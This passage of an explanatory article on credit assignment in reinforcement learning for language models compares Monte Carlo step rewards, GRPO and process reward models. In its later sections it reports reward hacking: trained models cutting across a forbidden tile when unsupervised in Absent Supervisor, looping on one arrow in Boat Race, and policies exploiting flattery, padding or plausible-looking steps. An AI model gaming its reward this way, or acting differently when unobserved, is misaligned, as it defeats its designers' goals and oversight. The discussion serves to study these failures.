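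That makes 20 continuations per rollout. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the average continuation is about half as long as the rollout, so together the continuations contain about ten times as many tokens as the rollout. This matches the measurement that continuations took 91% of all generated tokens. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates, while training with the Monte Carlo reward made 50.

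| Basis of comparison | Monte Carlo reward's accuracy relative to plain GRPO |
|---|---|
| Equal number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Equal generated tokens | −14.3 points |
| Equal training time | −7.8 points |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because the computer generates continuations in large batches and never trains on them. Sampling only one continuation per cut also reduced the deficit at equal tokens, to 6.8 points. The larger samples had added little precision because the randomness of the continuations contributed only 4% of the average squared size of the update.

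In another experiment, the researchers allowed rollouts of up to 768 tokens and gave four variants as much training time as plain GRPO took to use up its token budget.

| Variant | Accuracy relative to plain GRPO |
|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −3.3 points |
| One continuation per cut | −1.1 points |
| Value changes replace the shared advantage, with four updates per batch | −1.1 points |
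| Training on the continuations as well | −5.2 points |

None of the four beat plain GRPO. The result for one continuation per cut was not statistically significant, and its margin of error does not rule out a gain of about half a point. A simple critic came closest to making up for its added training time. Its better version led GRPO by 0.7 points at equal tokens but trailed by 0.7 at equal training time, because fitting the critic slowed training.

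Accurate credit can also do harm if it is weighted too heavily. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the Monte Carlo reward five times the weight of the shared advantage, and the model's accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Throughout the decline, the part of the update that only step credit can supply stayed almost exactly aligned with an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. The researchers suspect that the policy over-optimized the extra reward.

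The deficit at equal tokens recurred at 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but each of those comparisons used only three pairs of runs. It is still unclear whether these results hold for larger models or much longer rollouts. Knowing which step mattered could help more in an agent's rollout of 131,000 tokens, but the continuations would also use more tokens.

Singh and colleagues also adapted published methods instead of reproducing them. The variant that replaces the shared advantage is based on VinePPO, whose developers reported better results than GRPO when they sampled nine continuations at every reasoning step. SRPO avoids much of the extra computation by branching at one point and replacing half of the ordinary rollouts. However, Samanta and colleagues matched the methods roughly, by number of rollouts per problem, and did not test them at equal training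 time.

All these comparisons measure accuracy, not how often verbal tics or useless reasoning appear before and after a change in the credit rule. They therefore don't show whether finer credit reduces spurious habits even where it doesn't raise scores.

### What finer credit leaves unchanged

The algebra example shows which errors finer credit can reduce. The shared credit of −0.5 for the sign error is the sum of +0.4 from the equation before it, −0.7 from the error itself, and −0.2 from what followed. The +0.4 was already fixed when the policy dropped the sign, so on average it favours no choice over another, just like a baseline. The −0.2 varies between continuations, but these changes average to zero because the value after the error is already the average of what follows, so only the step's own −0.7 remains on average.

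Exact step credit therefore gives the same update on average as shared credit, but with less noise. This assumes one update per batch and ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes step-level advantages as intended to reduce variance. Less noise means less drift, so finer credit should help against tics that spread because they happened to appear in successful rollouts, but it does not change the average direction in which the reward pushes the policy.

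If rewards are given for the wrong thing, that direction is wrong, as in the earlier case of a reward model that gives padded responses higher scores. In the Shapley example, the calculation correctly assigns 1.5 points to the flattering opening, because the reward model gives flattery a higher score.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested finer credit on tasks where they knew that the reward differed from the goal. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, for language models. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which is used in training, and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In *Absent Supervisor*, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing the tile always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present.

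The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At the largest size, the observed reward reached about 40 and the hidden score about 25. To test whether coarse credit was the cause, they replaced GRPO with GiGPO on this puzzle and one other, and the outcome did not change. Li and colleagues had found that GiGPO beat GRPO by 14 points on ALFWorld, so the method can help on some tasks.

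Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to exploration. The policy never tries the safe route, so there is no step for finer credit to reward. This fits the other puzzle, *Island Navigation*, where the observed reward equals the hidden score. Smaller models mistook water for the goal and drowned, which ended the penalty for each further step. Dividing the reward more finely can't credit a policy for reaching the goal if it never gets there.

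However, exploration can't fully explain Absent Supervisor. The safe route takes more steps, so it earns less reward whenever the supervisor is away. A policy that tried the safe route would learn to take it only under supervision, and would learn this sooner with more accurate credit.

The limit is clearest in *Boat Race*, although the researchers do not report a GiGPO run on it. Agents receive the observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want complete laps. Trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped on and off a single arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the task and earned an observed reward of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42.

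Çağatan and Zhao suggest that GRPO's coarse credit made this failure worse, because a nearly complete lap scores about the same as stepping back and forth. But by these figures, even successful laps earned only about two points more, so dividing the observed reward among the steps might do little to steer the policy toward laps.

### Process reward models as new evaluators

A *process reward model* is a network that estimates the probability *q* that a step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. People can label the steps used to train it, or a program can label them by sampling continuations. Because the model judges each step separately, it can change what gets rewarded and reduce the credit for flawed positives. Dividing the outcome reward more finely cannot do this if the bad step doesn't lower the chance of a correct answer.

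How a trainer adds up the judgements can introduce a new incidental preference. Suppose the model gives every step a probability of 0.9. If the reward is the sum of the probabilities, a five-step solution scores 4.5 and the same solution padded to ten steps scores 9. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula that uses log *q* for each step, where *q* is the step's probability, which gives totals of about −0.5 and −1.1. This removes the reward for padding, but the policy can now raise its score by leaving out any step the model might doubt.

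The judgements can also be wrong. According to the textbook, if a process reward model favours steps that look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites earlier research in which these models often relied on shallow signs of consistency rather than on how one step supports the next. Process reward models can therefore have the same biases as ordinary reward models, and a long solution gives the policy many steps at which to exploit them.

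*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) considers process reward models more vulnerable than whole-answer reward models to wordy, empty steps. As evidence, it cites the standard deviation of token length, which was 71.7 for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. This shows that step lengths varied widely, but not that padding raised the reward. A direct test would be to pad a step without changing its content and score it again.

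In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on school mathematics. They used a rule instead of a learned model to score each solution by the share of its steps that matched calculations in a reference solution. Accuracy reached 63.73%, compared with 53.75% when they rewarded only the final answer.

| Reward | Accuracy on the full test set | Solutions with valid reasoning | Average deviation from the reference number of steps |
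|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 |

The abstract describes the reasoning under the steps-only reward as more valid and closer to the reference length, but these results show the opposite. Checking steps improved the answers and worsened the reasoning, even though the reward penalized solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Rewarding matching calculations apparently did not prevent contradictions and repetition between them.

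The experiment changed the evaluator but did not test finer credit in the sense of continuation sampling, because it combined the step scores into one number per solution and GRPO gave that number to every token. The small weight on the final answer was a further change to the evaluator. With that weight, 27 of the 45 solutions had valid reasoning instead of 10, while accuracy on the full test set fell by less than three points.
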